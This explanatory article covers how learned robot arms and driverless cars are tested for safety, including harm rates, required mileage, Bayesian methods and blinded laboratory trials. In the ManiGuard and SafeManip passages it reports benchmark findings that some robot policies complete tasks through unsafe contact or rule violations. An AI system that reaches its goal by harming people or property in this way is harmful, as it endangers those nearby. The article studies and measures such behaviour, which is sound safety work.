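# How learned robots and autonomous vehicles are tested for safety

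## What a safety test of a learned machine has to show

Robots and driverless vehicles increasingly act on learned policies, which are models trained on data to turn sensor readings into actions. Testing such a machine for safety means gathering evidence about how often it harms people or property, how badly, and under which conditions. The methods come from older fields, including road-safety statistics, clinical trials and software engineering. Most of the evidence so far concerns driverless cars and robot arms that handle everyday objects.

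### Why reading the code does not settle the matter

To train a robot arm, engineers record many demonstrations of a task, such as taking a jar off a shelf. Each recording pairs camera images, joint angles and a written instruction with the movements that followed. Training then adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network until it assigns a high probability to the demonstrated movements when given the same images and instruction. In *ManiGuard*, a safety benchmark for robot arms, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) further trained four existing robot models this way, with 40 demonstrations for each of 200 household tasks. In use, such a model takes in the current images and outputs a short series of movements. After the arm has carried out eight of them, the model takes in new images and repeats the process.

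A driverless car runs an automated driving system, the hardware and software that do all the driving within stated conditions, without human supervision. Its learned parts detect pedestrians and vehicles in the sensor data, predict where they will move, and choose a path and a speed. Some developers split this work among several models and combine them with hand-written rules, while others use one network for most of it.

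An engineer who reads the hand-written rule "stop if an obstacle is closer than two metres" can work out what the machine does at one and a half metres. The code of a learned policy consists mostly of instructions to multiply and add weights, often hundreds of millions of them, and no line concerns obstacles. The weights fix the output for any single input, so an engineer can compute the response to one image, but there are too many possible images to check them all. As Liu and Feng (2022) point out in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, even a small 224-by-224 image has about 50,000 pixels, each of which can vary. Behaviour also depends on facts outside the code, such as how slippery a cup is or how hard the next driver brakes.

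So testers have to run the machine, and how they run it matters. One cheap method, called open-loop testing, replays recorded footage and compares the policy's steering with the human driver's, frame by frame. The footage continues as the human drove, whatever the policy does. In closed-loop testing, the policy's actions take effect. If the car steers ten centimetres too far left, the next image shows the lane from a position the human driver never occupied, where the training data may be thin, and the next error may be larger. A driver alongside may also swerve in response.

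*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, describes a robot that must wash a cup but closes its gripper without securing it. The position estimate may have been stale, the grip unsuitable or the movement late, and the miss alone does not show which. Everything the robot does next starts from that missed grasp. For this reason, testers usually count rollouts, each of which is one complete run of a policy on a task, on hardware or in simulation.

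### Harm, and why finishing the task is a poor guide to it

The first thing to establish about a safety test is whether its conditions match the conditions of use. A system's operating domain is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to work. Standards call this the "operational design domain". *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, defines it by the conditions for which engineers specifically designed the system. A robotaxi's operating domain might be the streets of one city, in any weather except snow.

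A failure is any departure from the system's requirements, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines *harm* (2013) as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. It defines a *hazard* (2013) as a potential source of harm, and *risk* (2013) as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A knife in a robot's gripper is a hazard. If the robot drops the knife into an empty sink, that is a failure without harm. If the knife cuts someone, there is harm, even if the robot then finishes its task.

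The harm rate is the number of harmful events of a stated severity per trial, hour or mile. It differs from the rate at which a machine fails at its task, and either rate can be high while the other is low.

| Outcome | Robot arm | Driverless car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task done, safely | Puts a glass on the shelf and touches nothing else | Delivers its passenger without incident |
| Task done, unsafely | Puts the glass on the shelf after striking someone with its elbow | Delivers its passenger after clipping a cyclist |
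| Task not done, safely | Closes its gripper on air and stops | Pulls over in a safe place and stays there |
| Task not done, unsafely | Drops the glass, which breaks on someone's foot | Crashes on the way |

Robotics researchers have traditionally reported only whether the robot completed the task. In the ManiGuard benchmark, Peng and colleagues wrote the safety rules separately from the task goals. In one group of tasks, for example, the arm has to move a container, and the rule requires it to put the lid on first. A program checks the rules at every simulated step and lets the rollout continue after a violation, so each rollout gets separate results for the task and for safety. Between 6 and 21% of the trained policies' successful rollouts broke a rule. Two policies completed nearly the same share of tasks, 32.0% and 31.8%, but one broke rules in 23.8% of its rollouts and the other in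 17.5%. In *SafeStage* (2026), another robot-arm benchmark, 23.9% of all rollouts were unsafe successes. That share would be higher if it were calculated like ManiGuard's range, from successful rollouts alone.

A safety score on its own can mislead just as badly. Before the extra training, the policies in ManiGuard looked fairly safe: they broke no rule in 78 to 83% of rollouts. They also completed fewer than 2% of the tasks. In at least half of those "safe" rollouts the arm never touched an object that mattered to the task. Peng and colleagues therefore split the violation rate into two factors:

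violations per rollout = share of rollouts in which the arm touches a relevant object × share of *those* rollouts with a violation.

Anyone who quotes a harm rate has to give its denominator, because training can lower violations per attempt while raising violations per rollout. For the policy π0.5, training raised the share of rollouts in which the arm acted from 41 to 84% and cut the share of those attempts that led to a violation from 54 to 21%, so violations per rollout fell from about 22 to 17.5%. For a smaller model, SmolVLA, violations per attempt also fell, but the arm acted so much more often that violations per rollout rose from 17 to 37%.

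Task success is still relevant to safety. In *SafeManip*, Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) counted violations per opportunity, where an opportunity is a moment when a rule comes into force, such as the start of a grasp. Typical violations were letting go of an object halfway into a cabinet, or touching a clean bowl after touching raw food. Failed rollouts had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per opportunity as successful ones. In plating and serving tasks, though, successful rollouts had about 0.10 violations per opportunity, compared with 0.06 for all rollouts. Some policies evidently reached the goal through unsafe contact.

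These counts come from simulators, and "safe" means only that the robot broke no rule on the list. When Peng and colleagues repeated some of the tasks on a physical arm, rates of safe success in simulation correlated closely with those on hardware (0.88), but violation rates showed almost no correlation (0.09). The finding that a robot can complete a task unsafely seems well supported, but the exact percentages are not reliable estimates for real kitchens.

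### Three risks that tests tend to miss

The best-known difficulty is that dangerous events are rare, so most of the data a test collects contains almost no information about them. Liu and Feng call this the "curse of rarity". If a harm occurs once in 1,000 rollouts, a test of 20 rollouts has about a 98% chance of missing it. Deaths on the road are far rarer, since a car as safe as a human driver would be involved in one only about once in a hundred million miles. Driving is also hard to test because weather, light, road layout and the behaviour of other road users combine into more situations than anyone can list, and a fatal situation may be a combination of conditions that are each ordinary.

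Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of conditions in the test and the mix met in use. Even a large, careful test can be irrelevant if the conditions change. Peng and colleagues changed one thing at a time (the colour of the target object, the wording of the instruction, the position of the objects or the room in the background) and kept the safety rules the same. Rephrasing the instruction with synonyms for some of the verbs and prepositions reduced SmolVLA's safe successes to nearly zero. For other policies, a new background or a recoloured object did more harm than rephrasing. A person would hardly notice most of these changes, so testers cannot easily guess in advance which ones will matter to a given policy.

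The remaining risk is harm that falls unevenly on people or places, which averages hide. A fleet that averages two injuries per million miles could have that rate everywhere, or it could cause one per million across nine tenths of its miles and eleven per million in the remaining tenth, perhaps around a hospital where many people use wheelchairs and the perception model detects them late. ManiGuard shows that averages can also hide differences between tasks. Its trained policies broke rules in 21 to 42% of the rollouts in which they touched a relevant object, but never in the tasks that involved picking an object out of clutter. To find an uneven risk, testers have to record who was exposed and where, and collect enough data on each group to estimate its risk. Rare events are even harder to measure in these smaller samples.

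### What 12 out of 20 and 14 out of 20 can show

Suppose policy A completes a task safely in 12 of 20 rollouts and policy B in 14 of 20. B looks better by ten percentage points. Judging how reliable this comparison is requires three statistical ideas.

A confidence interval is a range computed so that, over repeated studies, it contains the true value a stated share of the time, usually 95%. For $k$ successes in $n$ rollouts, one common version, the Wilson interval, has the endpoints

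$$\frac{k + \tfrac{1}{2}z^2}{n + z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{n + z^2}\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

This gives 39 to 78% for A and 48 to 85% for B, so the ranges mostly overlap. Smaller samples leave more uncertainty. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on automated robot training, tabulates the same formula for ten trials, and even with ten successes out of ten, the interval extends down to 72%.

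A false positive is a result that indicates a difference where none exists. If policies A and B both had a true success rate of 65%, about 62% of such experiments would still show a gap of two or more successes, so treating that gap as proof of a difference would produce a false positive more often than not. The usual convention is to limit false positives to about 5%, which here requires a gap of six or seven successes.

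That strictness makes real differences easier to miss. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size when it exists. If the true rates were 60% and 70%, 20 rollouts of each policy would detect the difference about one time in ten. Raising the power to 80%, a common target, takes roughly 360 rollouts of each. Low power can mislead in safety work, because "we found no significant difference" sounds reassuring but may mean only that the study was too small to find one.

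Robotics papers often have this problem. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, cites a worked example with 20 rollouts per policy in which even an 18-point gap leaves a better than one-in-ten chance that the lower-scoring policy is actually better. For the ten-point gap between A and B, the chance is about one in four if the tester starts with no view about either. The review estimates that it takes about 100 rollouts to report a single rate to within ten points. It also warns that if the claim is that a policy can handle unfamiliar objects, the sample size is the number of objects, so 100 rollouts with one new mug count as a sample of one.

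Even a narrow interval applies only to the conditions that the testers sampled. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) assumes that testers draw environments independently from a fixed distribution, and its interval is for average performance over that distribution. More rollouts narrow the interval but don't account for distribution shift, and an average can still hide harm that falls mostly on one group.

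### From test results to approval

Verification checks whether a system meets its written specification. Validation checks whether the specification, and the system built to it, are suitable for the system's actual use. For example, a robot arm that never exceeds its written force limit passes verification, but validation should reveal the problem if that limit is high enough to break a child's finger. Certification is a decision by an authority or accredited body that the evidence satisfies its rules.

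International rules for approving driverless cars are still being put in place. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had approved common safety requirements and a shared method of validation. The regulation on approvals is still legally a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that it will be considered adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object within six months.

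Several kinds of evidence can support such a decision. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of a related UN proposal, lists simulation, track tests, road tests and monitoring after release, along with a safety case (a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use) that brings their results together. Statistical theory links an amount of failure-free operation to a limit on the harm rate. Randomised trials, some of them blind, assign policies to cases at random. Crash records allow a comparison with human drivers, and incident reports and recalls show how particular failures happened. Failure searches look for conditions under which a system fails, but don't estimate how common those conditions are. Mathematical proof can rule out some failures if its assumptions hold where the system is used.

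## How much failure-free operation a rare harm requires

Suppose a robot arm completes 50 rollouts and hurts nobody. Its harm rate is probably not high, but it need not be zero. If each rollout causes harm with probability $p$, and the rollouts are independent, the chance that all $n$ of them pass without harm is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

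$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were above the bound, fewer than one test in twenty would be free of failures. After 50 clean rollouts the bound is 5.8%, and after 1,800 it is 0.17%. Running 1,800 rollouts on physical hardware is a lot of work, but an arm with a harm rate of 0.17% that did 100 tasks a day would still hurt someone about once every six days. The true rate may be much lower than the bound, but the test can't show that.

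### The mileage needed for road deaths

In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than human drivers. By 2015, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode without a death. The rule of three puts the upper bound on their death rate at about 230 per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate, so their record gave almost no evidence about how deadly they were.

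Kalra and Paddock also worked out the mileage for two harder tasks, and repeated the calculations for injuries and crashes:

| What the test has to do (95% confidence) | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no events during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
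| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row follows from how much counts of rare events vary by chance. A count of $x$ deaths has a 95% margin of about $\pm 1.96\sqrt{x}$, or $1.96/\sqrt{x}$ as a share of the count. That share falls to 20% at 96 deaths, which would occur over 8.8 billion miles at human drivers' fatality rate.

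For the third row, let $H$ be the human death rate and $\lambda$ the fleet's lower one. The required mileage is

$$n = \lambda\left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{H-\lambda}\right)^2,$$

where 1.645 sets the false-positive rate at 5% and 0.842 sets the power at 80%. Without the second number the answer is 5 billion miles, but a test of that length would miss the improvement half the time. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small improvements are extremely expensive to prove. A 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles.

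The study also converted miles into years, using a fleet of 100 cars that drive day and night at 25 miles per hour. That fleet would take 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. These times are out of date, since Google had 55 test cars when the study appeared and commercial fleets are now far larger. The required mileage doesn't depend on fleet size, but 2,500 cars driven the same way would cover the first distance in six months and the second in about 20 years.

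### How well the assumptions hold

The 275 million figure assumes that nobody dies during the test. Because the test uses 95% confidence, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of passing, and a fleet twice as safe has only a 22% chance. The test can allow for deaths if the fleet drives further, to 435 million miles with one death or 578 million with two. A lower confidence level requires fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for vehicle components, and at that level 64 million miles without a death would be enough.

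*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's mileage for showing an improvement relies on the Gaussian (bell-curve) approximation, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The error is small for a 20% improvement, because the fleet would have about 43 deaths over 5 billion miles. But for a very safe fleet, the formula gives too few miles. If the fleet were 90% safer than human drivers, the formula would require only 70 million miles, over which there would probably be no deaths. By the rule of three, zero deaths in 70 million miles is still consistent with a death rate four times the human one. An exact calculation gives a requirement of a few hundred million miles.

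The assumption that miles are independent is more doubtful. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out what the usual statistical model requires: no two events happen at once, their expected number grows in proportion to the distance, and one event doesn't make another more likely. Deaths break these conditions whenever a crash kills several people. If every fatal crash killed two, the same death rate would mean half as many crashes, and the failure-free distance needed would double to 550 million miles. Shared software causes a similar problem. A fault in recognising flooded roads could affect dozens of cars on one wet night and none for the rest of the year, so a million dry miles provide little information about it.

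Distribution shift limits the result too, since 275 million miles on quiet suburban roads would reveal very little about city centres at night. The human death rate also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Kalra and Paddock treated it as known and constant, which they acknowledge makes their mileages optimistic.

### The 1993 arguments about extreme reliability

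Aircraft engineers had faced the same problem decades earlier. US guidance for airliners set a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation, though it exempted software faults. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this target is not excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But a billion hours is 114,000 years of operation for a single unit, and by the rule of three, establishing the rate with 95% confidence takes three times that long without a failure.

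Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by asking what someone with no prior opinion should believe after a system has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. Under their model, the chance that it runs for another $t$ hours without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. For an even chance of running another billion hours without failure, it must first have run that long without one.

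Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, set a stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a whole ten-hour mission. At that rate, waiting for a single failure would take 1.14 million years with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units.

One approach is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In a reanalysed experiment, one program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. Frequent faults show up before rare ones, so progress slows. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same pattern in a command and control system, where a 3.6-fold increase in the mean time between failures took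 nearly twelve times as much testing.

The other approach is redundancy. If three separately written programs vote on each output, and each fails once in a million runs, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs, provided their failures are independent. Testers can measure a failure rate of one in a million, so redundancy would solve the problem if failures were independent, but they aren't. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions failed independently. Some inputs are hard for every version, much as heavy rain can degrade both a camera and a laser scanner. Testing also can't confirm independence at the low failure rates where it matters. Butler and Finelli give an example in which joint failures happen a thousand times more often than they would under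 independence, yet 100 years of testing would most likely reveal none.

At 25 miles per hour, human driving causes about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours, nearly 300 times the rate allowed for airliners. Butler and Finelli define "ultrareliable" systems as those with less than one failure per 10 million hours, so human driving falls just outside the category. Car fleets are also large, and Littlewood and Strigini accept that extensive operational use can show that a product is reliable. The 1993 arguments are therefore stronger against claims that developers make before release than against claims made once thousands of cars are in service, when the public is already bearing the risk that the test was meant to measure.

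One response is to rely less on the software. Under British nuclear guidance cited by Littlewood and Strigini, designers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs more protection has to get it from separate safety mechanisms. Researchers have also looked for ways to establish low harm rates with fewer miles of driving.

### Counting evidence from before the road test

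The rule of three ignores other evidence about a car's safety, such as simulations, track tests and design reviews. Bayesian statistics can include it. An assessor first states a prior, a probability distribution that represents beliefs about the harm rate before the test, and then updates it with the test results to get a new distribution, the posterior. But hardly anyone can defend a complete distribution for something as uncertain as the death rate of a new car.

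Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is at most $\varepsilon$". Many priors fit that statement, and the assessor uses the least favourable one. Let $p$ be the highest acceptable rate, $\theta$ the stated confidence and $n$ the number of miles without a death. The least favourable prior places all of $\theta$ at exactly $\varepsilon$, and the rest just above $p$, where an unacceptable rate is most likely to survive the test unnoticed. The posterior confidence that the rate is acceptable is then at least

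$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-pn}}.$$

For driverless cars, let $p$ be the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and suppose the developer designed the car to be 100 times safer, so that $\varepsilon$ is a hundredth of $p$. An assessor who is initially 90% confident that the design achieved this needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts at 50% confidence needs 273 million miles, almost the same as RAND's figure. A sceptical assessor who starts at 10% needs 476 million, which is more than the rule of three suggests.

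One objection is that the result depends heavily on the assessor's initial confidence. An assessor who starts out 95% confident of a hundredfold improvement needs no road miles at all, even though that claim is far harder to verify by driving than the claim that the car matches human drivers. Littlewood and Strigini noticed the same dependence in ordinary Bayesian inference. To conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours, an assessor more or less has to believe it at the start. They argue that such beliefs need a scientific basis, and that a developer's good reputation rarely provides one.

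The method also fails after a death unless the assessor commits to a lowest plausible rate. "At most $\varepsilon$" includes a rate of zero, so the least favourable prior can put all the probability assigned to that range at zero, which the death has ruled out. The guaranteed confidence then falls to zero. Conservative Bayesian inference is therefore most useful for finding out how much prior belief a safety claim depends on, but it does not supply that belief.

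### Changing the test plan as results come in

A developer can adjust the test mileage as results come in instead of fixing it in advance. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017) models a manufacturer that decides every quarter how much to test next. The model represents belief about the rate of hazardous events with a gamma distribution, a flexible curve over positive numbers. One of its parameters increases by one with each hazardous event, and the other increases by one with each block of testing. The manufacturer receives a reward when the probability that the rate is below the regulator's limit reaches a set level, such as 95%, and incurs a penalty for each hazardous event. The calculation works backwards from the final quarter to find the best amount of testing for every possible test record.

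Much of the resulting advice concerns when to stop testing. When the observed rate is already above the limit and the manufacturer cares only about the coming quarter, further testing is worthwhile only if approval is worth about 1,800 times as much as avoiding one hazardous event. With several quarters left and few tests completed, a small amount of further testing can make sense. Fairly firm evidence from simulations that the rate is half the limit reduces the road testing needed. But if simulations suggest a rate at 90% of the limit and are only moderately reliable, the manufacturer needs more road testing than it would with no simulations.

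Adaptive plans can prevent wasted or reckless testing, but they don't increase the information gained from each mile, and their repeated checks can raise the chance of wrongly passing a fleet. Suppose a tester passes a fleet if it has had no deaths by 275 million miles, at most one by 435 million, or at most two by 578 million. Each check on its own has a 5% chance of passing a fleet that is only as safe as human drivers, but the chance that such a fleet passes at least one is 9.4%. Testers can correct for this by making each check stricter, which requires more miles. Morton and colleagues avoid the correction by using Bayesian intervals, which they acknowledge lack the long-run guarantee of a confidence interval. Importance sampling means simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then weighting the results. It gets more information from each run, but only if the simulator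 is accurate.

### Extrapolating from near-crashes

Near-crashes are far more common than crashes, so a tester might estimate the crash rate from how often cars come close to one. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood, provides a method. The tester measures the safety margin in each encounter, for example the time to collision, which is the number of seconds until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. The tester then keeps only the encounters with a margin below some threshold $u$ and fits a curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to how far below it they fall. A crash is an encounter in which the margin reaches zero. According to the fitted curve, the chance that a close encounter ends that way is

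$$\left(1 + \xi\,\frac{u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

where $\sigma$ sets the typical shortfall below the threshold and $\xi$ determines how quickly larger shortfalls become rarer. Multiplying by the number of close encounters per mile gives a crash rate.

The result is very sensitive to $\xi$. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds and a $\sigma$ of 0.2 seconds, about one close encounter in 1,800 ends in a crash if $\xi$ is close to zero, one in 270 if $\xi$ is 0.1, and one in a million if $\xi$ is −0.1. Estimating $\xi$ to within 0.1 takes roughly 400 close encounters. The result is a rate of crashes, so the tester must also estimate what fraction of crashes are fatal.

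More data would help with these problems, but not with the assumption that crashes are simply more extreme near-crashes. That seems reasonable for a car that tends to brake slightly late, since it will have many narrow escapes for every collision. It seems wrong for a car whose perception model fails to detect a person in a wheelchair, because the car drives on without braking, and its earlier encounters, in which it detected everyone, give no warning. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about software in general. A bridge fails under too much load, so engineers can test it with increasing loads, but software tends to fail on particular combinations of events, so testers have no single stress to increase.

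Betschinske and colleagues reviewed proposals for reducing the field testing that assisted and automated driving requires. They found several promising, but all had missing steps or other serious shortcomings, and none could fully replace field tests. Continental's automated-driving business, which would presumably benefit from shorter tests, funded the work.

### What survives a software update

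These calculations all assume that the system stays the same, but developers keep changing their software. If the fleet of 2,500 cars receives an update every month, each version drives about 46 million miles. If nobody dies in those miles, the upper bound for that version is 6.6 deaths per 100 million miles, six times the human rate. Combining the miles of all the versions gives a much lower bound, but this assumes that no update made the cars more dangerous.

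Littlewood and Strigini considered that assumption unsafe because a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on the harm it might do. They thought confidence in a repair could come only from running the repaired system for a long time without a failure. They also cited evidence that some large programs stop improving after a long history of fixes, because each new fix is as likely to make the program worse as better.

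Discarding all earlier evidence after every update would also be excessive, and conservative Bayesian inference gives some idea of how much to keep. The assessor who was 90% confident in the hundredfold improvement needed 69 million failure-free miles. If an update made before any road testing has a 10% chance of undoing whatever the design had achieved, the assessor can guarantee only 80% confidence in the new version, and the failure-free mileage needed more than doubles, to 144 million.

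The size of that doubt depends on what changed. Littlewood and Strigini allow evidence to carry over when the parts of a system interact in simple, well-understood ways, for instance because safety-critical functions run on separate hardware. A new hand-written rule about stopping for school buses might qualify, if engineers can show that it affects nothing else. Retraining a neural network usually doesn't, because it can change any of the weights and so alter the network's response to situations unrelated to the reason for the update. The developer can rerun old tests on the new version, but those tests cover only the situations someone thought to include or happened to record.

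A developer might instead point to its record of safe updates. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this argument, again for someone with no prior opinion. After $n$ successes in $n$ attempts, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten safe updates in a row, that probability is 11 in 12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next update is unsafe. This assumes that all ten were safe, but 46 million miles per version is too few to show that for deaths. Evidence builds up faster for more common harms. By RAND's mileage figures, the same fleet could detect a 20% reduction in reported crashes in about six weeks and in reported injuries in three and a half months. With monthly updates, though, even those results would mix several versions of the software.

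## Randomised laboratory trials of robot policies

In a laboratory, testers can freeze two policies, give both the same task with the objects in the same places, and randomise the order in which they run. Such a trial is the most reliable way to find out which policy completes a task more often. It is harder to run on a driverless fleet, where the software keeps changing and no two cars meet the same traffic. A randomised trial could also compare harm rates, but the number of rollouts needed rises steeply as the harm gets rarer.

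### How a blind comparison works

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) describes an unusually careful protocol from the Toyota Research Institute. To compare three policies for putting a kiwi in the middle of a table, for example, testers first fix 50 starting arrangements of the kiwi and the other objects. For each arrangement, they run a bundle of three rollouts, one per policy. Before each rollout, the operator puts the objects back in place using a screen that overlays a picture of the intended scene on the live camera image. Without this step, one policy might get easier arrangements by chance, and 50 rollouts per policy are too few to even out such differences reliably.

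Every policy is tested on every arrangement, and only the order of the policies within each bundle is random. Most drug trials instead randomise which treatment each patient gets. The order matters because conditions drift during a day of testing. If policy A always ran before policy B, a gradual change in the light could be mistaken for a difference between the policies.

The operator doesn't know which policy is running, because one who hoped for a particular result might place the objects in slightly easier positions, wait longer before ending a stuck rollout, or count a borderline result as a success. Waiting time alone can change the outcome. In the Toyota tests, the operator decided when to end a hardware rollout, whereas simulated rollouts stopped at a fixed time limit. For one task, turning a mug the right way up, the policies succeeded more often on the real robot than in simulation.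 When the team cut off the real rollouts at the simulator's limit, the success rate fell to a similar level. Blinding is imperfect, since an operator may come to recognise a policy by the way it moves.

While the robot works, the operator fills in a rubric of yes/no questions, such as whether the robot grasped the apple and whether it dropped it. Some questions cover milestones, the steps that a successful rollout has to include. The share of milestones reached is a second score, called task completion, alongside success or failure. A robot that reaches nine of ten milestones but misses the last one has failed, but its task completion is 90%. On long tasks, where most rollouts fail, this score distinguishes between policies that would otherwise tie at zero successes.

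Operators make mistakes, so a separate group rechecked about 27% of the nearly 2,700 hardware rollouts that the TRI LBM Team had recorded, including some from earlier rounds of testing. The two sets of labels differed on 2.31% of success-or-failure judgements and 6.25% of individual rubric answers. Errors of that size hardly affect a comparison between success rates of 50% and 80% if they are about equally common for both policies, which blinding helps to ensure. They would be serious in a test of harm, because if a harm occurred in 1% of rollouts and operators mislabelled 2%, the errors could outnumber the real cases.

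### What the Toyota study found

The team tested whether a policy benefits from training on many tasks before it specialises in one. It trained a general policy, which it calls a large behaviour model, on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, 545 of them its own and the rest from public datasets. It then fine-tuned this model, training it further on one task at a time, and compared each resulting policy with one trained from scratch on that task alone. The comparison used 1,800 rollouts on a pair of robot arms at a table and more than 47,000 in simulation, generally with 50 real or 200 simulated rollouts for each combination of task, policy and condition.

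The table shows how often the fine-tuned general model had a significantly higher success rate than the single-task policy.

| Tasks | Setting | Normal conditions | Distribution shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Included in the general training | Simulation | 3 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Included in the general training | Hardware | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| New and short | Simulation | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| New and long | Simulation | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
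| New and long | Hardware | 2 of 5 | Not tested |

In simulation, the shift consisted mainly of new lighting, camera positions, colours and textures. On hardware, the team moved the task to a robot station that had supplied no fine-tuning data for it, or added unfamiliar objects and clutter.

The rise from 3 to 10 out of 16 tasks is the study's most striking result, though a count of significant differences is a crude measure. An ordinary test has 80% power only for gaps of at least about 14 percentage points with 200 rollouts per policy, or about 27 points with 50, so the policies may well have differed on many of the tasks that showed no significant difference. Some of the significant differences could also be false positives, because the team limited the false-positive rate to 5% within each task but not across all of them. However, that would account for only about one task in 16. When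 the team pooled the simulated tasks, the general model's lead was also wider under the shift than under normal conditions. The evidence that general training made these policies more robust to such changes is therefore fairly strong.

However, the fine-tuned model did significantly worse on one simulated task under each set of conditions. Under normal conditions, it succeeded in turning a cup upside down in only a third of its rollouts, and in 89 of 200 the robot never left its starting position. Without fine-tuning, the general model did worse than the single-task policies in three of eight hardware comparisons and no better in the other five.

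For the long tasks, task completion was more informative than success. In one, the robot must core an apple, take a knife from a pot, unsheathe it, slice the apple, wipe the blade and put the knife away. In each setting the team tested, the fine-tuned model reached significantly more milestones on four of the five long tasks. On another long task, in which the robot sets a breakfast table, the single-task policy never succeeded, and the general model outperformed it even when fine-tuned on only 15% of the demonstrations. Overall, the team estimates that a fine-tuned general model needs three to five times less task-specific data to match a policy trained from scratch.

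### How far the Toyota results reach

The TRI LBM Team tested trained policies, not training methods. Training is partly random, so a second run on the same demonstrations would produce different weights $w$ and perhaps a different success rate. The success rate that belongs to a method is an average over all the weights it might have produced:

$$p(\text{success} \mid \text{data}) = \int p(\text{success} \mid w)\; p(w \mid \text{data})\; dw.$$

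The study's uncertainty estimates cover the first factor, the success rate of one set of weights. They leave out the second because estimating it would require training and testing every policy many times. Someone choosing between two finished policies can ignore this gap, but it matters more for judging whether general training is the better method, because the fine-tuned policies in the main comparison all started from the same general model.

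After the tests, the team found that its code had rescaled some of the general training data with numbers from a different dataset. The single-task policies didn't go through that training, so the mistake probably put the general model at a disadvantage. Repeating the hardware tests would have cost too much, so the team retrained the general model and ran it on simulated tasks, without fine-tuning. The corrected model did about as well as the original under normal conditions and better under distribution shift. *Data from: A careful examination of large behavior models* (2026), a public archive of the study's rollouts, includes these results, but the effect on hardware has not been measured. The study has since appeared in *Science Robotics* (Barreiros, Beaulieu, Bhat and others), and the abstract makes the same main claims.

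The choice of conditions also limits how far the results apply outside the laboratory. The team aimed for success rates of around 50% by making the tasks harder, because two policies that nearly always succeed, or nearly always fail, are difficult to tell apart. For the same reason, it avoided kinds of distribution shift under which most rollouts would fail. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to how reliable a robot would be in someone's kitchen, and the trials did not cover the harshest conditions.

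### Ranking policies by preference

A single laboratory has a limited range of rooms and objects. To test more widely, *RoboArena* (2025) uses a network of evaluators who compare policies on real robots, without a fixed set of tasks or locations. The evaluators compare two policies at a time and give feedback on which did better. They made more than 600 such comparisons of seven policies. According to RoboArena's developers, the resulting rankings were more accurate than those from conventional tests at a central site.

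To turn separate preferences into a ranking, the developers used the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952. It gives each policy $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and assumes that an evaluator prefers policy $i$ to policy $j$ with probability

$$\frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i + \theta_j}.$$

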